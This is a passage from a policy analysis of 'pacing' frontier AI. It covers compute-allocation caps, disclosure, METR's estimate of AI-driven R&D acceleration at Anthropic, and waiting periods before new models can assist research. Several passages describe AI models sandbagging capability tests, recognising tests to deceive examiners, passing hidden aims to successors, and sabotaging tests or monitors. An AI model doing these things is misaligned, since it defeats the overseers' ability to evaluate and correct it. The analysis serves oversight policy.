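Altman and Brockman want a limit relative to human ability, but a log-perplexity of 0.76 on OpenAI's code has no human equivalent. People are poor at guessing the next token, and GPT-3.5 could already beat most of them at it while being much worse at most intellectual work. Turning their principle into a rule would require knowing which score corresponds to which margin over human ability, and the published series cannot be used to work that out for models that do not exist yet.

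## Limits on how a company divides its computing power

When Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model in November 2026, it continued its smaller experiments. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that Amodei expects the continuing research to make up some of the lost time. Smaller experiments could offset a ceiling on training runs in the same way. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that pacing works much better if it also slows smaller-scale research, because fewer unused methods then build up.

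A limit on compute allocation lets a company own as many chips as it can buy, but allows it to spend only a set share of their time on making models more capable. That share includes experiments as well as the final training run. The company can use the remaining time to serve customers or support safety research, or it can leave the chips idle.

### Minimums for customers and for published safety research

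In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested that the US government impose two minimums on every frontier company. For example, a company might have to spend at least 70 percent of its compute on external inference and at least 25 percent on safety research whose results it publishes. It could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside nonprofits. That would leave at most 5 percent for capabilities work, including training, experiments and the AI agents that help with both. Either minimum alone would slow development if it were high enough. The government would track the capabilities of the companies' models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the percentages if progress was too fast or too slow.

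Raising the minimum for external inference to 100 percent turns the rule into a pause. No chips remain for training, and any chip not serving a customer must sit idle. The group sees this as a stopgap that a government could impose with little preparation while it developed a better policy. Companies could still generate large amounts of training data before the pause and use it afterwards, and their engineers would keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models.

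Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, gave a milder example in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in which 80 percent of compute would go to customers and 20 percent to all research and development.

A minimum for customers is usually easier to check than a direct limit on capabilities research, because an inspector has to establish that a request came from a real customer rather than work out what an experiment was for. But it treats all research alike. If a company has to give 95 percent of its chips to customers, its safety team competes with its capabilities team for the remaining 5 percent. The group added the separate safety minimum to avoid this.

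### The disclosure proposal of November 2026

Three months later, two members of the group proposed capping the capabilities share directly. Their proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), begins with disclosure because outsiders do not currently know how companies use their chips.

Each company would log every job that runs on its chips. Each entry would list the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the company would also keep the code, the datasets and links to any AI agent that started the job and any further jobs that it started. For customer inference, it would record the model, the number of tokens and whether the output later feeds into training. It would also keep the transcript, unless the customer's contract forbids retaining data.

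Chips differ in speed, so the company would convert chip-hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Capabilities work includes experimenting on algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training more capable models, and running internal inference that supports any of these.

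The table shows their example of a company's disclosure before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research. The figures are hypothetical.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer traffic that later feeds training | 2% | about 1% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
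| Other research and development, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer traffic that feeds training counts towards the capabilities total, which therefore falls from 66 to 20 percent. Most of the freed compute goes to customers. Safety and other non-capabilities research nearly triples to 11 percent, but that is less than half of what the August minimum would have required.

In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest limiting capabilities research to 15 percent from January 2027, a stricter cap than the one in the example. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI research on AI) by a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent a takeover by AI systems, and that governments should therefore use the year to adopt a more durable policy. They published quickly because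 they consider the matter urgent, and they are not very confident in any particular detail.

Companies would publish the split regularly, perhaps every two weeks, and outside auditors would check it. Each report would explain how the company made the estimate, how large the error might be and how it converted between chip types. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects the company had classified as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be drawn. If a tenth of the compute in that category were actually going to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would have about a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one such project. If only 2 percent were, the chance would fall to about 45 percent, and in either case someone would still have to recognise the project from its description.

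Dean and Larsen propose that companies first include the reports in the safety frameworks that California's frontier AI law requires, and later move them to a channel where a false statement carries real liability, such as financial filings. They expect a chief executive who is liable for the numbers to check them much more carefully.

Lifland thinks such disclosures are necessary for almost any form of pacing short of switching off the chips. Even a rule that doesn't limit compute, such as a ban on using new models for research, would need them, because a company could break it on chips that nobody was monitoring. Disclosure could also help before any law exists, because a company that slowed down voluntarily could prove it to its competitors.

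Fist and Khan are more cautious about requiring disclosure. In their recommendations for Noahpinion, they encourage companies to publish much more about their research and how far AI has automated it, but they would legally require only information about risk management. A breakdown of compute probably wouldn't count as such information unless a legislature decided that the breakdown itself measures risk.

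### How long a fixed share lasts

A cap on a share becomes looser in absolute terms whenever a company buys more chips. Suppose total compute grows by a factor r each year and the capabilities share drops at once from s₀ to s₁. After t years, the compute available for capabilities research is (s₁/s₀) × rᵗ times what it was before the cap. It is back at its old level when that expression equals 1, which happens after

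t = ln(s₀/s₁) / ln r years.

If a cap cuts the share of a company's compute used for capabilities research from 64 to 15 percent, and its total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the amount used for that research returns to its earlier level after ln(64/15) / ln(2.5) = 1.45 / 0.92, or about 1.6 years. A company that adopted the cap in January 2027 would reach that level again by August 2028.

The growth rate here is an assumption, and actual rates differ between companies. Outsiders can only estimate companies' total compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates, first released in September, of the compute that five leading American developers use, with a 90 percent credible interval for each. The next table shows how the result changes with the growth rate and the level of the cap, starting from 64 percent each time.

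| Cap on capabilities research | Total compute doubles yearly | Grows 2.5-fold | Grows 4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.1 years | 1.6 years | 1.0 year |
| 10% | 2.7 years | 2.0 years | 1.3 years |
| 5% | 3.7 years | 2.8 years | 1.8 years |

The cap still has an effect after that date. An identical company without a cap would always have 4.3 times as much compute for capabilities research, so the capped company reaches any given level about 1.6 years later. The delay does not grow, because research compute increases at the same rate with or without the cap. To keep research compute at the level the cap first reduced it to, a regulator would have to lower the cap by a factor of 2.5 every year, from 15 percent to 6 percent and then to 2.4 percent.

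Better methods would shorten the period further. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, effective research compute would grow 7.5-fold annually and return to its old level in about nine months. Recovery would probably take longer than that, because many new methods come from experiments, and the cap would initially remove about three quarters of the compute for experiments. Nobody has measured how much this would slow efficiency growth.

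The AI Futures Project acknowledges a related problem with timing. In its modelling, a cap set at a constant share gains most of its extra time while AI systems are still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and the systems can help more with safety research. Tightening the cap as measured capabilities rose would partly solve this, but the rule would then depend on capability tests, and companies would have a reason to make their models perform badly on them.

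### Where the boundaries are hard to draw

Safety research is the hardest category to define, because many experiments also advance capabilities. Training on human ratings, for example, came partly out of work on making AI follow people's intentions, and it also made chatbots far more useful. A company also knows much more than a regulator about what an experiment is likely to show.

Compulsory publication is meant to make the distinction between safety and capabilities research less important. A company that used its safety allocation for capabilities research would pay for all the computing and then have to give the results to its competitors. The AI Futures Project thinks this would remove most of the incentive to cheat. An auditor would then mainly have to check that the company had published the work, and outside readers could spot flagrant violations.

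But publication can make the safety research worse. Researchers learn most by studying the models and code that a company uses, and the company will not want to share these if everything the researchers work with becomes public. The group would therefore allow exceptions, agreed in advance, for code that reveals details such as a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors for further redactions, and the auditors would see the complete records and make sure that any advance in capabilities was still published. The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and would rise towards 25 percent once the arrangement was producing useful safety work.

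Even genuine safety research would speed up capabilities somewhat. When the group modelled its August minimums, it assumed that the 25 percent of computing power for safety helped capabilities as much as another 5 percent used on them directly, which raises the effective capabilities share from 5 to 10 percent. Publishing this research also passes any such advance to developers the limits do not cover, which matters more if they are only a few months behind.

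The November cap requires someone to classify the work itself. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements for a definition. Cutting the compute it covers should slow AI progress substantially, companies should not be able to escape it by relabelling their work, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. They point out that counting everything a company does as capabilities work would meet all three requirements. But they make exceptions for safety, so that companies can use compute for it, and for outside access to models, because it spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do.

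Their definition of capabilities work deliberately errs toward including too much, because wrongly counting a harmless project takes some compute from the company, while wrongly leaving out a harmful one could undermine the whole limit. They also ignore activities that need very little compute. They would drop the exceptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development if those proved too hard to judge. That would bring the cap close to the August minimum for external inference and again limit the compute available for safety research.

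Customer traffic creates a different problem because the same chip-hours can both serve a customer and generate training data. For example, a coding assistant used by thousands of engineers produces a record of attempts, corrections and test results that the developer can use to train its next model. In August the AI Futures Project wanted companies to agree not to train on customer data at all. Dean and Larsen would instead have companies flag the traffic that feeds training, including text that a model has paraphrased first, and count it as capabilities compute. Flagging is less disruptive, but it requires tracing data through a company's systems after the customer's session has ended.

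A developer can also have the work done elsewhere. It might sell access to its model to a contractor, which has the model attempt thousands of practice tasks, keeps the successful attempts and sells those to the developer. In the developer's log, this would look like ordinary external inference. The August proposal would stop companies from buying AI-generated data from outside. Dean and Larsen consider using outside compute and misclassifying capabilities work to be among the most worrying loopholes, because staff can drift into them without anyone telling an outright lie. They want the company to state explicitly in each report that it is doing neither.

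Some progress needs hardly any chips. An engineer may rewrite the software that runs a model so that it produces tokens in half the chip time. The company can then serve twice as many customers with the same chips, but it can also generate twice as many practice attempts for reinforcement learning within its 15 percent cap. A count of chip-hours would not show the change. A regulator could lower the cap to compensate, but it would first have to learn about the improvement, and companies regard such methods as trade secrets.

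### What companies would lose and gain

Companies that gave up research compute could earn money by using it for inference, which customers pay for. Demand was strong in late 2026. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* cites an estimate by the consulting firm SemiAnalysis that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract had risen 60 percent in a year. Start-ups were signing contracts with unreliable suppliers because they could find nothing better. A single company that moved chips from research to inference would have had little trouble selling the capacity.

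The result is less certain if every frontier company does this at once. In Dean and Larsen's example, the share of compute that serves customers rises about 2.7-fold. Prices would probably fall, so revenue would grow by less than the number of tokens sold. Cheaper AI would benefit customers and might open up uses that are too expensive now. It also fits one of Fist and Khan's conditions for a good policy, which is that the policy should not slow the spread of existing AI and should speed it up if possible.

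The models on sale would improve more slowly. Companies under the same cap would not lose customers to one another for this reason, but they might lose some to developers outside it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* expects American companies to lose revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese ones. ChinaTalk also argues that a developer that gave up a large share of its compute would fall behind proportionately less, because each further gain in capability requires multiplying compute. This also makes the limit less effective, since a company that cut its research compute by three quarters would reduce its progress by less than three quarters.

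Some chips would stand idle because customers use AI less at night and at weekends, when companies can otherwise use the spare capacity for research. A rule that measured the split over two weeks would let a company balance quiet hours against busy ones, but under a minimum of 100 percent the spare chips would have to stay idle. Companies also keep some chips in reserve for breakdowns, and new racks take time to enter service, which is why the example has 7 percent idle both before and after.

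The cap would affect research staff immediately. Companies already ration compute, and Hindustan Times reports that the researcher Noam Shazeer told one of his teams at Google that the company had cut the team's allocation in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards. Under an industry-wide cap, researchers who wanted more chips could not get them by moving to another capped company, but an uncapped company could recruit them more easily.

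A percentage also favours large companies. At 15 percent, a developer with the equivalent of two million H100s may use 300,000 of them for capabilities research, while one with 100,000 may use 15,000. A new laboratory with no customers would have to leave most of its chips idle. Exempting companies below a certain size would solve this, provided that large developers could not route their research through them. The rule also gives a company a reason to sell inference below cost, because every additional 85 chips it uses to serve customers allow it to use 15 more for research.

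### Should the compute come from research at all?

The cap's effect depends on what has driven recent progress, which is disputed. The METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes on perplexity credits much of it to efficiency. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, writing in a personal capacity, reports a contrary view from some sceptics, who observe that Anthropic's capabilities seem to be growing because its spending on compute is growing even faster. A cap would act on the main cause of progress if the sceptics are right. Its effect would be weaker and harder to predict if the METR employee is right, though it would still limit the experiments through which people and AI agents find efficiencies.

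Ball worries more broadly that fear of recursive self-improvement will lead to policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as pathological. This criticism applies less to a cap on compute than to most alternatives, because an experiment counts the same against the cap whether a person or an AI agent runs it. But the cap would still slow the development of the more capable models that he hopes will advance fields such as biomedicine.

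Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, questions whether most of these proposals move chips in the right direction. In his economic model, a company divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. A regulator tries to minimise the risk of catastrophe without reducing service to customers by more than a set amount or delaying any capability beyond a deadline. Extra compute for safety can come from customers, which does not change when new capabilities arrive, or from capabilities research, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait for better models. The better source depends on how much customers would gain once the period of rapid development is over. If that gain is above a certain threshold, the regulator should take compute only from customers; otherwise, it should also take some from capabilities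 research.

With Gan's baseline figures, taking compute from customers early on for safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting risk is smaller. The best rule he tested that also cuts capabilities research improves on this by less than one percentage point. If the same were true in reality, moving chips from research to customers, as in Dean and Larsen's example, would miss most of the benefit. But the starting probabilities are assumptions, and the regulator's deadlines rule out long delays from the start. The model is therefore stronger evidence for giving safety research more compute than for the claim that slowing down achieves little. Someone who thinks safety depends mainly on human work and public adaptation, which need time more than chips, would expect extra safety compute to reduce the risk less.

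Kokotajlo warns that if companies keep buying chips during a slowdown and the rules then collapse, the race will resume with far more compute than before, perhaps ten or even a hundred times as much. With total compute growing 2.5-fold a year, a company that dropped a 15 percent cap after two years and returned to 64 percent would immediately more than quadruple its research compute, to about six times the level before the cap. His group's plan for an agreement with China therefore calls for destroying data centres built after the deal if the deal breaks down. Within one country, relaxing the cap gradually would be less drastic, but it would work only if the rules ended in an orderly way.

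Fist and Khan prefer to wait until automated research passes a risk threshold, which avoids slowing down unnecessarily if the danger never appears. The AI Futures Project replies that preparation takes practice, and it recommends an early trial with a safety minimum of between 5 and 20 percent. Its members disagree about whether aggressive pacing would already be worthwhile, but all support a moderate version now. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues for working out the details early because pacing is easy to endorse but every mechanism for it has flaws, and policymakers who have no developed option will choose a bad one.

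Evan Hubinger, the alignment researcher whose idea inspired the minimum for published safety research, now prefers restricting which models a company may use internally. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) respond that a compute cap is about as good or slightly better because it slows research immediately. They concede that restrictions on models have longer-lasting benefits, and they would adopt both if politics allowed.

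## Limits on using AI to build AI

Hubinger's preferred restriction would let a company use its chips however it liked but would limit which AI models could help with its research. The economist Noah Smith, in his introduction to Fist and Khan's essay, wrote that the biggest question in the pacing debate is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI. How much such a limit would slow a company depends on how much of its research AI already does, and most of the good evidence on that comes from Anthropic.

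### How much of the research AI does now

Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code the company adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The count is Anthropic's own and does not measure how much faster research goes. People still decide what to build, and code that takes little effort to produce encourages them to write programs they would otherwise have done without.

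The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls on the company's Slack, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double their estimate a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The testing nonprofit METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

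Earlier work by METR helps explain the doubt. In a survey of AI use published in May, METR (2026) distinguished how fast people finish tasks from how valuable the work is to their team. Speed can overstate value because people take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that were not worth doing before. A researcher whose agent draws twenty charts in an hour may feel that she has saved a week, but if she needed only two, she has saved half a day. The same month, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

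METR then used Anthropic's internal data to try to measure the company's progress. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis. METR published the findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

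The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had put the figure at 1.7 in its technical report on Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. Three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October.

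The estimate depends a good deal on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

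METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old rate without the additional help from AI. AI's effect would then be large, but far below the twelvefold gain that employees reported.

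Most of this help comes from AI assisting people. Anthropic staff told METR that fully autonomous contributions played a smaller role, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of the conclusions matched his own, including that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. His statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

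Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that describing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. That is plausible, but Anthropic's earlier public account gives good reason to want more than its word. In its public risk report of August, the company stated that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company acknowledged in the private version that the true speed-up might plausibly exceed a factor of 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development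 amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

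The public evidence includes no comparable independent assessment of the other developers. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", Freedom Bunker reports, and OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. This extrapolation assumes that the self-improvement loop can sustain itself, which the measurements so far do not establish.

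### From a total ban to a short wait

The strictest limit would forbid any use of AI in AI research. Inspectors would not have to work out which model had done what, but researchers would lose even basic programming help, including help they had before the recent acceleration. If METR's estimate is roughly right, Anthropic's pace would fall to about its 2025 level or below. The AI Futures Project treats such a ban as the extreme case and considers it less sustainable than a limit on newer models.

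A capability ceiling would allow researchers to use any model below a set score on a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. They could still invent better methods and train better models, but they could not use models above the ceiling for research until the regulator raised it. The feedback loop of AI improving AI would therefore stop getting stronger at a chosen level. A developer near the ceiling would have a reason to make a model do badly on the test. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect this by giving the model some extra training on AI research tasks and having AI auditors search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance.

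The group's best guess is a simpler rule that would allow only models that finished training at least nine months ago to conduct or assist AI research. The permitted models would improve over time, so the regulator would not have to measure anything or choose a new ceiling. Developers would also probably release models to the public before they could use them for AI research, which would give the public time to learn what a model could do before it helped build a better one.

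A waiting period is an age rule with a shorter delay, and it usually applies only to models that are much better than their predecessors. The length of the delay makes a great difference. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's internal "Model 4" finished training in September or October. If it finished on 15 October, Anthropic could use it for capabilities research from 29 October under a 14-day wait and from 13 January 2027 under a 90-day wait. A nine-month rule would delay that use until mid-July.

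According to the AI Futures Project's modelling, the age rule would allow faster progress than the group's compute minimums while AI is still relatively weak, and slower progress later, which is the timing the group prefers. The group still thinks a well-run limit on assessed risk would do better, because assessors could respond to a particular dangerous model instead of slowing everything by the same amount.

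### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's rule

On 30 November, Amodei proposed a speed limit as one of five principles for legislation. It would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and according to Freedom Bunker, a qualified agency could extend it. Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". He thinks AI cannot yet do it but may be able to soon.

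*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes a law under which a developer with a "significantly more capable" frontier model would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. The wait would give people time to study the new model before it is used to build its successor. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which slows the chain reaction without shutting the reactor down. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

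Amodei's other principles would add checks during the wait. They include a risk assessment whenever a company begins to train a frontier model or use it internally, and mandatory tests by government or licensed outsiders who could block internal training as well as release. On its own, a wait that ended on a fixed date would let a company start using the model even if the tests had gone badly.

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter restriction for itself. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at developing upcoming models, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, published by CNA. Work on safety and security is exempt. Parekh notes that Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments, which leaves Anthropic free to drop them.

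In The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Reuters pointed out that Anthropic's 14-day wait is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants for everyone. Amodei answers that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time and that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting work on the next generation immediately. Competition probably explains much of the gap. He says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days alone could lose much of its lead.

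Rivals have given no sign of waiting for Anthropic. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, who called the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He objects that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it, and that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from newcomers. The law would not cover developers well behind the frontier, which weakens the objection about newcomers. The objection about officials has some force against the regulator's power to extend the wait, since an agency that could prolong it for one company but not another could decide which of them led the industry.

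### An invented example

A toy example with invented figures shows how the length of the wait affects the pace of AI progress. Suppose each new generation of AI needs six months of research at the starting speed, and each new model doubles the speed of research once researchers may use it. Until then, they continue with the best model already allowed. The example ignores the time that a training run takes no matter how fast the research goes.

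With no wait, five generations take 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 months, which adds up to 11.6 months.

With a half-month wait, the first generation still takes 6 months. For the second, researchers work at the starting speed for half a month, then do the remaining 5.5 months of work at double speed in 2.75 months. The second generation therefore takes 3.25 months instead of 3. Each later generation also takes a quarter of a month longer than it would without the wait, and the total is 12.6 months.

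With a three-month wait, researchers take 3 months to do half of the second generation's work at the starting speed and 1.5 months to do the other half at double speed. While the second model waits its three months, researchers use the first model to do all 6 months of the third generation's work at double speed. The second model then becomes available and raises the speed to four times the original, so the fourth generation takes 1.5 months. The third model is still waiting when work on the fifth generation starts, so that also takes 1.5 months. The total is 16.5 months.

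| Generation | No wait | Half-month wait | Three-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 3 | 3.25 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1.5 |
| Total | 11.6 | 12.6 | 16.5 |

The limit slows development the most, proportionally, when AI systems are building their successors fastest. A three-month wait makes the second generation take 50% longer and the fifth take four times as long.

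A waiting rule also causes little delay if new models do little to speed up AI research. When a single model is waiting and the wait ends before the next generation is complete, a wait of w months adds w × (1 − 1/k) months to that generation's development, where k is the factor by which the new model speeds up research. If k is 2, a three-month wait adds 1.5 months. If k is only 1.1, it adds about eight days. The AI Futures Project hopes that people who doubt rapid self-improvement will accept such a rule, because their own view implies that it would hardly slow development.

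The total delay is shorter than the sum of the waits because research continues during them. In the example, four three-month waits add 4.9 months, instead of the full year they would add if research stopped. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, make the same point using the AI Futures Project's much more detailed model. They find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, since researchers would keep working with an AI model only slightly behind the newest.

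A short wait also becomes less effective as the generations get shorter. If the example continues with a half-month wait, the four generations after the fifth take a total of less than a month. With a three-month wait, they take a little over two months. By then the older models are so fast that researchers can finish one or more generations before the newest model is allowed to help. This is a reason to let an agency extend the wait, or to start with one closer to nine months. With a nine-month wait, the first five generations in the example would take 21.8 months.

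### What counts as AI research

Each of these limits, except switching off all internal use of AI, has to define what counts as AI research. Under the AI Futures Project's rule, auditors would have to decide from a model's activity whether it had been conducting or assisting such research. The group thinks this is doable with some iteration. People currently disagree on the definition, and even if they agreed, classifying the work from activity logs would be a large job.

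Anthropic's rule depends on the purpose of the research, while Dean and Larsen's compute cap depends on its effect. Suppose an engineer asks a two-day-old model to repair the software that assigns jobs to the company's chips. She wants to stop it crashing, but the repair also keeps the chips busier, so the next training run gets more done. A test of purpose would probably allow the repair, but a test of effect would forbid it. The case is realistic, since the data METR examined at Anthropic included improvements in compute utilisation, inference efficiency and data efficiency as well as in training methods.

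A test of purpose is easier for staff to follow, but it relies on the company to judge its own intentions. A strict test of effect would keep a new model out of nearly all internal engineering. One compromise would be to list the most important systems, such as training code, experiment code and the software that runs on the chips, and bar a new model from changing them for any reason during the wait.

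A model can generate training data without contributing any research ideas, yet this data can contribute more to the next model than most experiments do. A new model might write thousands of practice tasks, or solve them so that the next model can learn from the solutions. A company could have the model generate this data during a 14-day wait and start training on it on day 15. To prevent that, the rule would have to apply both when the model generates the data and when the company uses it. Conversations with customers raise the same problem if they later become training data.

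Models also grade the output of other models. In reinforcement learning, a program can check whether code runs, but a company may need a model to judge whether an explanation is clear or a research plan is sensible. A better grader improves the model being trained, so replacing last year's grader with the newest model uses AI to build AI, though the people who run the training might regard it as a routine software update.

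Shared tools also complicate the rule. Product teams and researchers may use the same coding assistant, so a company that wanted to give its product staff the new model at once would need to keep researchers on the old one. Someone who does both kinds of work would have to switch models between tasks. If the company had already put the new model on sale, a researcher could also reach it through an ordinary customer account. The simplest answer is to bar the new model from all internal work except the exempt uses, but that makes the rule more burdensome and gives product teams a reason to oppose it.

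"Significantly more capable" has to be defined by a number, and developers could stay below any threshold by improving their models in small steps. If a law required a wait for a model that gained at least 5 points on some index, a developer could train three models in a row, each 4 points better than the last, and gain 12 points without waiting. Comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait would prevent this, but lawmakers would still have to choose an index. Benchmarks of well-specified tasks may not measure the ability to choose a promising experiment, which could matter more for research than another few points on a programming test.

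Anthropic's phrase, a model that "advances the frontier", could refer to the best model in the industry or to the company's own best model. Under the first reading, a company in second place could start using a much better model immediately. Under the second, every developer would have to wait after each real advance, even if it was only catching up with rivals. The second reading is stricter and probably easier to apply, because a company knows its own models better than its rivals' unreleased ones.

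Even the starting date is open to argument, because developers often keep training a model after they start using it. If every update restarted the waiting period, the model might never become available for research. But if updates never restarted it, a company could start the period with an early version and improve the model during the wait. A sensible rule would restart the period when an update produced a large enough gain, which again raises the problem of measuring gains.

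### Keeping a misaligned model away from its successor

Besides slowing development, the waiting period is meant to guard against a model passing hidden aims to its successor. A new model may have picked up aims that its developers did not intend and have not noticed. If it then writes the training data, grades the attempts and edits the code for the next model, it can influence that model's aims. The next model would be more capable and perhaps better at hiding the same aims. The AI Futures Project says one advantage of the nine-month rule is that it delays the point at which AI systems could sabotage research or align the next model to themselves.

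The delay helps because people can examine the new model while older, better understood ones do the work. If they catch it misbehaving, they can withdraw it before it helps build its successor. In the hypothetical example with a three-month wait, the second model doesn't help build the third, and the third doesn't help build the fourth. But the second model does help build the fourth and fifth, so the wait delays a model's influence on later models without ending it.

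The value of a fixed wait depends on whether people can find the problem in the time allowed. A model that can recognise tests, as GPT-6 Astra often did, could pass 90 days of examination as easily as 14. The older models may have hidden faults too, perhaps the same ones, if the company trained them in much the same way. A fixed wait is therefore a fairly weak defence against a model that is good at deceiving its examiners. It is more useful against faults that show up with ordinary use and careful monitoring, and developers' models have certainly had such faults.

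### What the rule would cost safety research

Safety researchers use AI for the same reasons that other researchers do, so a rule that kept the best models from them would slow work on alignment, monitoring and security, the work the extra time is supposed to make possible. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during its recent delay, and Parekh notes that the company's own models found many of them. If its engineers had been limited to models at least nine months old, they might have missed some of those flaws while attackers elsewhere had better tools.

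Anthropic exempts safety and security work from its 14-day period. The AI Futures Project would also like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would give them up if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade. It alternatively suggests reserving a minimum amount of compute for published safety research and banning AI-assisted safety research on the rest of the compute. Developers could then use new models for safety research only where outsiders would see the results.

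An exemption for safety research also weakens the protection against a misaligned model. A new model barred from writing training code for its successor might still design the tests the successor has to pass, or build the monitor meant to catch it cheating, which are some of the best places for sabotage. A narrower exemption would let researchers run the new model to study it and to look for software flaws that people then confirm, while older models did the rest of the safety research. With a wait of 60 or 90 days, this would slow safety research only slightly, as it would capabilities research, because the older model is not far behind. With a nine-month wait in a fast loop, the older model could be several generations behind, so the restriction would give much more protection but also slow safety research much more.

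## How much time the limits would buy, and what must be confirmed in it

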